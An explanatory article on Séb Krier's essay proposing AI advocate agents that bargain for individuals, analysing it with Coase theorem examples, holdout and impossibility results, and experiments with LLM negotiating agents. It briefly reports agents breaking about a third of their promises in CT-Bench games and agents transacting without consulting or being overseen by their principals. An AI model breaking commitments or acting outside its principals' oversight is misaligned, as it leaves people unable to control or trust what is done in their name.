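# Séb Krier's "Coasean Bargaining at Scale": AI agents that negotiate for individuals

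## The essay's proposal and the economics behind it

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) is an essay by Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Krier proposes that every person have an AI agent that bargains for them with the agents of neighbours, companies and public bodies. He argues that such agents would make negotiation so easy that people could use private deals to settle many of the conflicts over noise, traffic, fumes and building that governments now settle with rules. The title refers to Ronald Coase, a Nobel laureate in economics whose work on private bargaining supplies the essay's theory.

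Krier leads DeepMind's Frontier Policy Development team. Benzell and Fradkin introduced him as the company's policy lead for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM* (2026), an episode of their economics podcast. In both the essay and the episode, he spoke for himself, not his employer. He trained in law, and the Foresight Institute's profile *Séb Krier* lists work at two international law firms, a job as head of regulation at the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, and a research post at Stanford.

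The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and funds AI prototypes, published the essay as a guest post on its blog in autumn 2025. Krier cites a paper dated 12 September, and one reader's written reply is dated 29 October, so the essay appeared between those dates.

Krier wanted to offer a positive vision, which he thought the debate about AI badly lacked. He contrasted it with the views of two camps. One treats AGI as something like a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that a central authority must control it, perhaps by merging the laboratories into a government monopoly. The other, which includes "e/acc" (effective accelerationist) libertarians, wants to develop AI faster and do without the state. Krier thinks both are wrong about the state, and his reasons come from economics.

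### Externalities, transaction costs and the Coase theorem

An externality is a cost or benefit that one person's action imposes on others who had no say in it, such as noise from a party or smoke from a factory. The usual remedies are a ban, a limit or a tax. Coase saw that the people involved could instead strike a deal. In an example from CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, banana production on nearby plantations harms fishermen, and both sides gain if the fishermen pay the plantation owners to grow fewer bananas.

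Krier says deals like that are rare because of transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding the people affected, agreeing terms with them and enforcing the deal. Under the Coase theorem, if the law makes clear who has which right and bargaining costs nothing, private deals reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start.

Suppose that a party is worth $80 to the host and a quiet evening is worth $50 to the neighbour. If the host has a right to make noise, the neighbour would offer at most $50 to stop the party and the host would want at least $80, so the party goes ahead. If the neighbour instead has a right to quiet, the host can offer, say, $65 for permission, which leaves each of them $15 better off than if there were no party. The party goes ahead in both cases, and the right only affects who pays.

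Now suppose bargaining costs $40, in time, awkwardness and perhaps a written agreement. Nothing changes if the host holds the right, since the host needs no deal. If the neighbour holds it, a deal would create $80 − $50 = $30 of value but cost $40 to make, so the party doesn't happen and the $30 is lost. In general, where the person harmed holds the right, a deal is worth making only if the value of the activity minus the harm exceeds the cost of bargaining. If bargaining cost $1 instead of $40, the party would go ahead, with $29 left for host and neighbour to share. Most of what Krier hopes for from AI agents depends on cutting bargaining costs in this way across millions of small conflicts.

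The reasoning about whether a party happens also applies to how much of something people do. Coase's example was a rancher whose cattle damage a farmer's land, and Galiani puts numbers on it in *AI at Your Side*. Each steer does $100 of damage and sells for $300. The fourth steer costs $250 to raise, so it earns the rancher $50, and the fifth costs $300 and earns nothing. A rancher who must pay for damage stops at three, because a fourth would earn $50 and cost $100 in compensation. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer will pay between $50 and $100 to be rid of the fourth steer and next to nothing to be rid of the fifth, so the herd still ends at three.

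Krier acknowledges that Coase saw costless bargaining as a theoretical benchmark and did not think the world worked that way. The benchmark is useful because it makes people ask which particular friction prevents a deal that both sides would want. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper on competing firms that automate their work, notes that Coase also acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down when there are many parties.

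### The argument in six steps

Krier writes as an essayist and doesn't number his premises. Set out in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. Externalities are everywhere. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that they are the rule, not the exception, in an economy with imperfect information and incomplete markets.
2. Central planners settle them badly, because the knowledge they would need is local and scattered among individuals, as Friedrich Hayek argued.
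3. People can settle many conflicts themselves. Coase argued this in theory and Elinor Ostrom documented it in practice. What mostly stops them is transaction costs.
4. AI agents will cut those costs drastically.
5. AGI will consist of many specialised agents, not one all-knowing system.
6. So the state can move from planning outcomes to guaranteeing the framework in which people and their agents bargain.

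The essay's opening premise is an odd basis for defending private deals. Greenwald and Stiglitz traced market failure to what people cannot see about each other. For example, an insured driver who takes less care raises everyone's premiums, but the insurer cannot observe the carelessness. They also showed that well-chosen taxes could in principle leave everyone better off, which is why, as Krier notes, their result became an intellectual basis for modern regulation. Krier accepts their explanation of market failure but rejects the regulatory remedy. His alternative requires agents to reveal hidden information, which is a good deal more than making conversation easier.

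Krier distrusts the regulator's alternative because of Hayek's point. The knowledge that matters is practical and momentary, such as which nights the baby sleeps badly or which delivery can wait. Krier quotes the urban planner Alain Bertaud, who wrote that planners cannot know why a household picks one location over another. On this view, people reveal such knowledge only through their choices. But if so, software that asks people questions and watches their habits will also get some preferences wrong, a problem Krier doesn't fully resolve. The software's task is easier than the planner's because it covers one person instead of a city, and Krier grants that its picture of that person would never be perfect.

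Ostrom's evidence supports Krier's proposal less than he suggests. She documented communities that governed shared fisheries and forests through intricate local rules of their own. This is good evidence that people can manage without a distant ministry, but weaker evidence for a market in small payments between strangers, since those communities relied largely on shared rules and mutual monitoring. Krier wants to add prices to the kind of bargaining Ostrom studied, and that combination is new.

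Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in the economics working paper *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. But they expect new frictions too, such as congestion and deliberately obscured prices, and leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Obadia (2026) goes further in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, writing that AI is already "collapsing" Coasean transaction costs. Krier thanks Obadia for comments on the essay, so this isn't quite independent support. Krier's own figure, that legal work costing $10,000 today might cost pennies tomorrow, is an illustration, not an estimate.

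One reader who replied on the Cosmos Institute's site raised a different worry, that some friction is useful. Writing a job application used to take enough effort that employers could infer something about how much the applicant wanted the job. AI now lets anyone send hundreds of tailored résumés, which may have made it harder to match people to jobs. The same could happen to noise complaints. A neighbour who knocks on the door at midnight shows that the music matters to them. It would be hard to infer that from an automatic claim for compensation unless something else deterred exaggerated claims.

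Krier argues that AGI will be many agents because running a hugely general model for every small task is expensive. He expects companies to compress general models and adapt them to particular uses instead. He compares talking about AGI as a single thing to talking about "Finance" that way. He allows that many of the agents may be derived from a few common models.

Krier takes his picture of the result from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a "new economic layer" in which agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. Tomašev and colleagues classify such economies by whether people design them on purpose or they emerge unplanned, and by how freely they mix with the ordinary human economy. They expect present trends to produce one that emerges unplanned and mixes very freely. They think it could allow unprecedented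 coordination but also create systemic economic risk and worsen inequality, and they discuss design choices, such as auctions, that might keep the agent markets steerable. Krier draws mainly on the hopeful part of the paper, though he too calls for a good deal of designed infrastructure.

### The advocate agent and the delivery truck

The agent that matters most to Krier is the personal advocate, which knows one person's preferences and negotiates for that person, its principal. Krier describes it as a fiduciary, a representative with a duty to put the principal's interests first. It would learn the principal's preferences from many conversations and from settings the principal adjusts, and it would keep learning as the principal changes. Its knowledge would be very detailed. One person might tolerate loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, and share a car if the detour adds less than ten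 minutes. Another might pay a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity, but only off-peak.

Krier points to two techniques for protecting this information. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and differential privacy adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any individual. He regards the privacy problems as important but not "fundamentally intractable".

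Krier's main example is a delivery truck that could take a shortcut through a residential street where a child with asthma lives. The residents' agents post a price for entry, a "clean air fee", and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of going around.

The numbers in this version of the example are invented. Twelve households live on the street. The agent of the family with the asthmatic child asks $2.00 to let one diesel truck through, and the other eleven agents ask 10 cents each, so the fee is $3.10. A detour would cost the delivery company $4.00 in fuel and the driver's time, so the truck's agent pays the fee and the company saves 90 cents. At half past three, the child is playing outside and the family's price rises to $5.00. The fee is now $6.10, which is more than the cost of the detour, so the truck takes the detour.

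A ban on through traffic would have added $4.00 to the truck's costs in the first case to avoid $3.10 of harm. With no rule, the truck would have driven through in the second case, doing $6.10 of harm to save $4.00. The fee produces the better outcome in both cases, provided that the agents have the values right. But the gain in the first case is only 90 cents, so twelve negotiations, twelve payments and a check that the truck really passed must together cost less than that, which would be impossible with human negotiators.

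The example also assumes that the residents start with a right to clean air. If the truck's operator had the right to drive through, the residents would have to pay the operator to stay away.

In Krier's next example, the traveller is a neighbour in labour who needs the fastest way to the hospital. Everyone's agents drop the price to zero or below, because the residents want her to get there quickly. Suppose that each of the twelve households would give 50 cents, on top of putting up with the fumes, to see her arrive in time. The fee becomes minus $6.00, and the money might go to other drivers for pulling over. The fee doesn't depend on her wealth. It does depend on the residents' goodwill, which a law giving priority to ambulances would not need, and on some way of verifying the emergency, because any agent could otherwise profit greatly by claiming that a trip was urgent.

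Enforcement is the part of the example that could most easily cancel out the savings. Krier concedes that enforcing some of these contracts might cost more than they are worth. He proposes automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the conditions are met, and reputation systems that penalize cheaters later. If a company still refuses to pay, the courts remain as a backstop.

Krier also describes the whole arrangement as a "correlated equilibrium", a term from game theory. In a textbook correlated equilibrium, everyone acts on signals from a shared source, and nobody gains by ignoring their signal as long as the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are the standard example. A fee that a company must pay against its immediate interest isn't self-enforcing in this way, so the arrangement depends heavily on contracts and someone to enforce them.

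Krier applies the same idea to a policy in his London neighbourhood that closed roads to cars at certain hours and annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. With agents, the roads would not have to close to every car, and a taxi could pay to cut through.

The sugar example comes closer to the hidden information that troubled Greenwald and Stiglitz. A poor diet raises costs for a shared healthcare system, and governments respond with a sugar tax, which falls harder on the poor and also hits people whose diet costs the system nothing. In Krier's alternative, a health insurer's agent looks at a person's eating habits, projects the future cost, and offers a lower premium if the person lets their advocate agent discourage sugary purchases. A soft drink company's agent might respond at once with a discount on a healthier drink. The scheme works because the insurer can now see eating habits that were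 previously hidden from it. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's site objected to this, asking people to consider the case from the position of an insurance company with access to their diet and exercise data. Once most customers accept the discount, refusing it starts to look like admitting to a poor diet, which makes the choice less free.

### Paying and voting

Krier distinguishes two modes of negotiation. In the first, willingness to pay decides the outcome, which he thinks suits commercial matters such as delivery routes. In the second, each person has equal weight regardless of wealth, which he considers essential for community values. Agents would switch between the two depending on the issue.

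The choice of mode can reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the twelve residents of the same street are deciding whether to close it to cars on Sundays. One would pay $100 to keep it open, and the other eleven would each pay $5 to close it, $55 in all. The street stays open if the decision depends on willingness to pay, but closes by eleven to one if they vote.

Who assigns each issue to a mode therefore matters a good deal, but Krier gives no rule for doing so. He names neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes, yet a few paragraphs later he calls a dispute over a developer's plan for an ugly building "a simple matter of economics" and has the developer's agent look for a price that the homeowners will accept. Someone has to decide that the building is a commercial question rather than a question of character before any agent can begin, so this political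 decision can't come from the bargaining itself.

### Aims and timing

Krier was more cautious on the podcast with Benzell and Fradkin in 2026 than in the essay. He repeated that negotiation at scale, for very little money, could solve problems now left to blunt rules, but then added "that's a big assumption". He said he hadn't really thought about timelines and that the essay was mostly "aspirational", an attempt to describe how things might go well. He also didn't want people to turn every part of life into a transaction, and said that being a good neighbour and taking part in civic life were worth preserving outside the market.

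When pressed on dates, Krier thought an agent that manages a calendar, identifies which meetings matter and arranges them with other people's agents was likely within a couple of years. He expected noise disputes to take longer, and democratic decisions made partly through agents to take longer still.

The essay suggests a smooth progression from office thermostats and household chores to parking disputes and then urban planning, with the same mechanisms scaled up at each stage. It's doubtful that success in the early stages would carry over so easily to the later ones. Two colleagues scheduling a meeting already agree on the goal and don't need a court to settle their rights, whereas neighbours who quarrel about noise disagree about who has a right to what. A good calendar agent would usefully show that software can represent a person's preferences and communicate with other software, but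 it would be little evidence of whether people accept payment for a bad night's sleep.

A trial somewhere between the two was due in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in Healdsburg, California. *Coasean bargaining in the real world* (Cosmos Institute, 2026) names Krier's essay among the inspirations for the experiment. Every visitor staying more than a day was to have an agent that could introduce people with shared interests, propose dinners and help negotiate community decisions. The participants were volunteers who had chosen to live together for a few weeks, so they were likely to get along more easily than the residents of an ordinary street.

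Krier expected noise disputes to come late, mainly for social and political reasons. A city council would have to adopt the system, residents would have to change their habits and accept the results as legitimate, and officials or others who benefit from the present rules might obstruct it. He mentioned Estonia, which has automated many parts of its government well, though its neighbours have not rushed to do the same.

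## Whether cheap negotiation is enough to reach agreement

Even if a city council adopted the system and residents accepted it, their agents would still have to reach agreements. Krier expects them to succeed because he thinks transaction costs are the main obstacle. He includes the difficulty of negotiating in those costs, which makes the claim hard to test. Some of that difficulty is effort, and software can do much of that work. But people also misstate what an outcome is worth to them, withhold consent to get a bigger payment, and leave others to pay for an agreement that benefits everyone. They would have the same reasons to do so if negotiation were free.

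### What agents make cheaper

An agent that knows its principal's preferences can contact a thousand other agents in seconds and draft a contract with each. Monitoring also gets easier wherever a sensor or a payment record shows whether someone kept a promise. But the principal now has to watch the agent. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, points out that transaction costs rise again if people don't trust their agents enough to let them work unsupervised.

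Krier concedes that agents shift some costs to computing, privacy protection and setup, but he argues that sceptics underestimate how much costs will fall, since agents don't suffer from fatigue or social awkwardness. His example of a $10,000 legal bill shrinking to pennies implies a reduction by a factor of about 100,000. He may well be right about search and drafting, but his argument doesn't address what people can gain by bargaining dishonestly.

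One reader who answered the essay on the Cosmos Institute's site doubted that suppliers would gain from bargaining. The reader argued that cheaper bargaining invites more bargaining, which creates bottlenecks, and that suppliers often have better uses for their computing power than haggling with customers, even when refusing might lose them a whole group of buyers. The reader proposed fairly large intermediary institutions as a remedy. A shop with one posted price may also refuse simply because it doesn't want a million agents bargaining it down. In *Coasean Keep-away*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show that transaction costs can be high even when few people are involved and nothing prevents them from talking. They call such costs voluntary in their subtitle.

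*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* gives some formal support to the reader who thought that some friction is a useful signal. In its model, bargainers who expect larger gains settle sooner, and information comes out faster when bargainers lose more from delay. This signal would disappear if agents lost nothing by waiting. But friction also harms some bargainers, because in the same model those who lose more from delay get worse terms. Both readers addressed Krier's essay directly.

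### The bargaining club

Krier addresses one of the harder problems, that of the holdout, who withholds consent to a deal that needs it in order to get a higher price. In his example, a developer needs the agreement of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, and one of them demands an absurd amount. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the minimum they would accept, and software combines these numbers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every owner receives the same clearing price. Krier argues that each owner then does best by reporting honestly, because overstating "just risks killing the deal" and "padding your number doesn't boost your check". Economists call a rule with this property incentive compatible.

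Krier doesn't specify how the software sets the price, which determines whether the club has that property. Suppose three owners have true minimums of $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the site is worth $240,000 to a developer. The minimums add up to $90,000, so the building would create $150,000 of value. If all three owners must consent and all receive the same price, the obvious rule is to set the price at the highest minimum. The developer then pays 3 × $60,000 = $180,000 and builds.

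If the third owner enters $80,000 instead, the developer pays 3 × $80,000 = $240,000, which is just worth paying, and the owner receives $20,000 more than before. She has little reason to worry that the deal will fail, because an honest report would bring her exactly $60,000 for something worth $60,000 to her, leaving her no better off than with no deal. She also doesn't need to know the developer's limit to expect a gain from padding her claim. If she thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $180,000 and $300,000, claiming $80,000 maximizes her expected gain, even though she expects it to prevent a worthwhile deal half the time.

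Krier's claim would hold if the price each owner received were always set by someone else's asking price. Suppose the developer needed only two of the three plots, bought from the two owners who asked for the least, and paid each of them the $60,000 that the third had asked. Neither could get more by inflating their own asking price. This works because the developer can do without any one owner, which isn't true when every owner must consent.

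A posted price restores honesty in a different way. If the club offers everyone $50,000, no owner can change the price, so none gains by lying. But the third owner says no, and $150,000 of value is lost. Any price from $60,000 to $80,000 would have worked, but whoever posted it would already need to know her minimum, which the club is meant to discover.

Voting is another solution. At $30,000 each, the first two owners accept, a two-thirds majority passes the deal, and the third owner is $30,000 worse off than without it. That may be a reasonable way to make decisions for a street, but it isn't the voluntary club Krier described, in which owners speak with one voice "without surrendering property rights".

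One payment rule makes honesty best for each owner, lets any owner refuse, and never loses a worthwhile deal. It pays each owner the deal's value to the developer minus the minimum amounts the other two owners would accept. The payments are $160,000, $170,000 and $210,000, which total $540,000. Even if the developer paid the full $240,000, someone else would have to contribute $300,000.

### Two impossibility results

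Economists have proved that, under fairly general conditions, no design avoids this choice. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied the simplest case, with one seller, one buyer and a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties are risk-neutral and value the object and money separately. Either can refuse a procedure they expect to lose from, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

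The result applies to any protocol that AI agents might invent. For any bargaining game that both sides play as well as they can, there is a simpler procedure with the same outcome, in which both sides honestly report their values to a broker. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no honest-reporting procedure works.

They also worked out how much is lost in one example, where the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. The best possible procedure then produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. One such procedure is for both to name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $40 will ask for about $52 and a buyer who values it at $60 will offer about $48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail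 this way, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so only about 16% of the total possible gain is lost.

That is a moderate loss, and much of Krier's case still holds for disputes between two neighbours. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, cites experiments in which people with private information usually reached agreement without much delay. The theorem also has exceptions. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

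The developer's prospects are much worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them and these values are independent. They proved, under very mild further conditions, that the chance of an efficient yes falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

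To see why, suppose that 1,000 owners have minimums spread evenly between $0 and $60,000, and that the site is worth $45 million to the developer. The minimums total about $30 million, so the project is worthwhile. But one owner's claim hardly affects whether the deal goes through, so an owner who would accept $5,000 has good reason to ask for far more. A price that no owner could influence would have to be close to $60,000 each for everyone to accept. That comes to nearly $60 million, more than the site is worth to the developer, so the project fails. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents form a bargaining coalition "in a nanosecond". Forming the coalition quickly doesn't solve this problem, and if each resident keeps a veto, having more residents makes it worse.

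Having many participants sometimes helps. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs that ordinary markets approach full efficiency as buyers and sellers multiply, since a buyer can pass over a seller who asks too much. Agents should therefore do better at selling rides or electricity than at obtaining consent from a whole street. The delivery truck falls in between, because it can take another road, which limits what the street can charge, but the street's fee is still the sum of every household's claim. If the eleven households that would accept 10 cents each ask for 20 cents instead, the fee rises from $3.10 to $4.20. The truck then takes the $4.00 detour, and both it and the households miss a deal they would have liked.

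### A tax on the price an owner claims

Krier grants that some owners could still name absurd prices, and he proposes two guardrails. Under the first, owners who do this habitually would lose voting weight or pay an "option fee", which he calls a "Harberger-style tax". The fee would be a percentage of the price they claim, charged periodically, so someone who blocks a development by valuing a home at $10 million would pay tax on $10 million.

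Under the self-assessed tax named after the economist Arnold Harberger, owners state the value of their property and pay tax on it, and anyone may buy the property at the stated price. Owners therefore pay more tax if they overstate the value and risk having to sell at a loss if they understate it. They can still gain by overstating it somewhat if the tax rate is lower than the yearly chance that someone would buy at the honest price.

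Krier doesn't mention the right to buy, and without it the tax only pushes owners to understate their prices. At a tax rate of 2%, the third owner could state $5,000, pay $100 a year, and still turn down the developer's offer of $50,000. The club could forbid her to refuse any offer above her stated price, but then the developer would have a right to buy her consent, and she would have given up part of the property right that the club was supposed to leave alone.

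The tax discourages long-running obstruction, because a claim of $10 million would cost $200,000 a year at the same rate. It does little to discourage the padding in the worked example, where an extra $20,000 on the claim costs $400 a year and may bring in $20,000 at once. The tax is also the same whether a claim is a bluff or reflects a sincere attachment, so an owner who really would need $10 million to accept the building must pay $200,000 a year for saying so.

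Krier puts more weight on his other guardrail, under which a coalition that vetoes a project must compensate everyone who would have gained from it, such as people facing higher rents. That would make obstruction expensive. But the people claiming compensation would have the same reason as the homeowners to exaggerate their losses.

### The incentive to stay out

Agreements can also fail because people prefer to break them while others keep them. *The AI Layoff Trap* makes this argument about companies that replace workers with AI. It argues against the general idea of giving each worker a bargaining agent, not against Krier's essay. In its model, a firm that automates keeps all the cost savings, but the workers it dismisses spend less, and all firms in the sector share the lost sales.

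Suppose there are five firms, and automating a task saves a firm $30 but cuts the sector's sales by $50, or $10 per firm. Each firm gains $30 − $10 = $20 by automating, whatever the others do. When all five do it, each saves $30 and loses $50. All five would be better off agreeing to hold back, but any firm that broke the agreement would gain $20. A coalition of four wouldn't be enough. Its members would hold back, because each task they automated would save $30 and cost the four of them $40 in sales, but the fifth firm would still gain $20 per task by staying out and automating. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can't solve the problem either, because much of the harm falls on rival firms outside the talks.

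The paper concludes that the fundamental obstacle is "incentive compatibility, not transaction costs", but the two partly overlap. It argues that firms can't bind each other partly because they can't observe how far their rivals have automated. Krier defines transaction costs broadly enough to include that problem, and agents with access to payroll records might reduce it. With good monitoring and a court, the firms could deter cheating, but they still couldn't make a firm sign if it refused, which is why the paper prefers a tax on automation.

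### Experiments with negotiating agents

Several experiments have let AI agents communicate at almost no cost, and the results depended heavily on the rules the agents operated under. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good, made it want another, and let the agents barter over several rounds. Small groups managed to trade, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Adding a central planner or letting agents issue IOUs helped slightly, though the IOUs never came to serve as money. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100%. In the run with eight agents, the exchange needed only 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages.

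The barter result counts against the hope that agents will build the institutions they need as they go along, but not against Krier's proposal, since his agents would have money from the start. The successful version was also the easy case in theory, because it was a market in goods that didn't require unanimous consent.

Disclosing private information can also prevent deals. In November 2026, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure on ten models in *Who Should Know What?*. In one setting, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price simultaneously. Some groups knew only how the traders ranked by value and cost, while others knew every exact figure. Full disclosure cut the gains that Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and those of Grok 4.7 agents from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sellers of every model asked for more when they could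 see the most that buyers would pay, and nearly all buyers offered less, so trades that would have benefited both sides did not happen.

Results in the other two settings were mixed. When one buyer and one seller could exchange four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the agreements became much more lopsided. In trades involving ten kinds of goods, where good swaps are hard to find, exact information improved the outcome for nine of the ten models. Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that knew both sides' exact values and looked for the deal with the largest total gain that both would accept, and it came close to the optimum. This resembles the software in Krier's club, but the researchers gave the mediator true values, while the club would have to get them from owners who have a reason to exaggerate. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When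 Agents Shop for You* that sellers can also infer a buyer's willingness to pay, without being told, from the way a shopping agent reflects the buyer's profile.

Binding contracts helped, as long as their terms were precise. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same model cross a four-by-four board, using up a coloured chip for each square, and on many boards at least one player needs the other's chips. The players could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but without a contract they broke an average of 32% of those promises. Contracts enforced automatically by software raised the joint score from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

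On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with an automatic one, and only 46% with one in ordinary language. Wyse and colleagues found that players with ordinary-language contracts relied on them too much and stopped making the extra trades they still needed. The six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were fairly old by mid-2026, and the games had only two players. Still, Krier wants agents to handle very nuanced preferences, and nuanced terms are harder to turn into code than a list of squares.

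Cheaper renegotiation can even do harm. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment in which a seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and a seller who foresees this won't invest. One remedy is a contract under which the buyer must either pay $15,000 or go without the product.

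Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, playing as sellers, invested in all 288 games with that contract. They invested in none of the games in which the buyer could let the option lapse and make a new offer. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the instruction to maximize profit. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, 67.2% of pairs invested under the renegotiable contract and 41.5% with no contract. The agents agreed on a sale in every game with the renegotiable contract, but they lost the $4,000 that the investment would have added, because both sides knew that the price could still change.

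Krier anticipates part of this problem. He writes that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy the incentive to invest, and he expects agents to agree to make some rules harder to change while noise and parking rules stay "perpetually negotiable". But a café owner deciding whether to pay for soundproofing is in much the same position as the seller in the experiment. The owner would want to know that the neighbours' agents couldn't renegotiate the price of noise the following week.

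## Starting rights, wealth and unequal agents

Before the café owner and the neighbours can negotiate a price for noise, the law has to give the owner a right to make noise or the neighbours a right to quiet. ScheerPost's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026) quotes Coase's 1960 remark that without an "initial delimitation of rights there can be no market transactions". The choice of who gets the right often affects the outcome, although under the Coase theorem it wouldn't if bargaining cost nothing.

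### Why the starting right can decide the outcome

A host values a party at $100. The family next door would pay at most $20 for a quiet evening, but if it already had a right to quiet, it would want at least $200 to give it up. If the host has the right to make noise, the party goes ahead because the family won't pay the $100 needed to stop it. If the family has the right to quiet, there is no party because the host won't pay $200 for permission. The starting right determines the outcome, even though bargaining is free and nobody lies.

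In the earlier example of the $80 party, quiet was worth $50 to the neighbour whether she was buying or selling it, and the theorem depends on those two values being equal. The family's two figures differ tenfold, probably for two reasons. One is wealth, since a tight budget limits what the family can offer but not what it can ask. The other is the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to acquire it. Krier concedes that both effects make the starting right matter even with perfect bargaining. He also describes how poverty can lower the asking price, as when a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now.

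Both of the family's outcomes are efficient, in the sense that no further deal would make the host and the family both better off. So efficiency is no basis for deciding who ought to hold the right.

Krier leaves open whether agents should correct the endowment effect or represent people as they are. An agent that dismissed the $200 as a bias and sold the evening for $60 would have agreed to a party the family wanted to refuse. An agent could reasonably point out the inconsistency and let the family decide. But better reasoning won't close the part of the gap between the two prices that comes from the family's budget, because that part isn't an error.

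Even where the starting right doesn't change what happens, it changes who gets paid, and therefore how much each side can bid in the next dispute. This is why Krier calls the initial allocation "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". On the street with twelve households, a truck paid $3.10 to avoid a $4.00 detour. At twenty trucks a day, the households would collect about $22,600 a year, of which $14,600 would go to the family with the asthmatic child. If the trucks had a right to drive through, the residents could offer at most $3.10 to keep each one away, which is less than the detour costs, so the same trucks would pass and the residents would get nothing.

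### Starting from existing law

Krier argues that centuries of court decisions have already settled many starting rights, so bargaining should begin from those, and democratic politics should change the ones that need changing. He admits that current democratic systems are slow and captured, and he hopes that agents will improve them.

This is sensible as politics, since a society that had to reallocate every right before anyone could bargain would never begin. But it undercuts his main example. Trucks can already drive down an ordinary public street without paying the residents, so if bargaining starts from existing law, the residents have to pay the trucks to stay away. The clean air fee only works after a council has taken a right from the truck operators and given it to the households, and the operators would have reason to lobby against that, because the fees would come to about 22,600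 a year on one street alone. Krier objects to pollution because polluters harm others without paying for it, but agents can't make them pay by bargaining if the law allows the pollution.

In 2026, Krier suggested to Benzell and Fradkin that an existing 11 pm noise curfew could determine who holds the right to decide about noise. Before 11, a neighbour who wants quiet would have to pay the host, and after 11 the host would have to pay the neighbour to keep making noise. People would then bargain from a rule they already know.

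With the family's figures, though, a party worth $100 to the host both before and after 11 would still end at 11, as it would under an ordinary curfew, because the family can't afford to stop it early and the host can't afford to extend it. A wedding party worth $500 to the host could continue if the host paid the family perhaps $300. That is a gain over a flat ban, but if people ask much more for their quiet than others will pay, such trades will be fairly rare and the curfew will still decide when most parties end.

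Existing law also has gaps. Benzell asked whether a man in a neighbouring office who doesn't shower has a right to smell, or whether his colleagues have a right not to smell him. Krier told Benzell and his co-host Fradkin that the question was highly political. His own default was the classical liberal view that the man owes nothing because he isn't harming anyone. The hosts objected that the man was certainly harming people.

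The same gap exists for personal data, which are worth far more money. ScheerPost argues that nobody has a general property title in them, so there is nothing to bargain over, and that lawmakers could fix this by defining one. In Krier's insurance example, the insurer's agent looks at a customer's eating habits. Depending on how lawmakers define the title, the insurer might have to pay for the data, or the customer might have to pay a higher premium to keep them private.

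### Bargaining with a weaker agent

A household that holds the right can still get a bad price if the other side has a better agent. Krier expects this problem to shrink as agents become cheap and uniform. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. In the meantime, governments or philanthropists could pay for basic agents, much as states pay for public defenders.

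Krier considers two options. The first is a voucher, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, that would be generous for democratic decisions, healthcare and education but would not cover disputes over parking or lawn ornaments. This would exclude some of the everyday conflicts that he hopes bargaining can settle. The second is a basic allocation of computing power that people could spend as they like, so officials would not have to decide whose disputes are important. He thinks a mixture might work best.

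The phone comparison is weaker than it looks. How well a phone works depends little on which phone the other caller has, but in a negotiation the side with the better agent can gain money at the other's expense.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence from a week-long classified-ads market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Its AI model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then had a Claude agent with a $100 budget, which posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. One agent bought its employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

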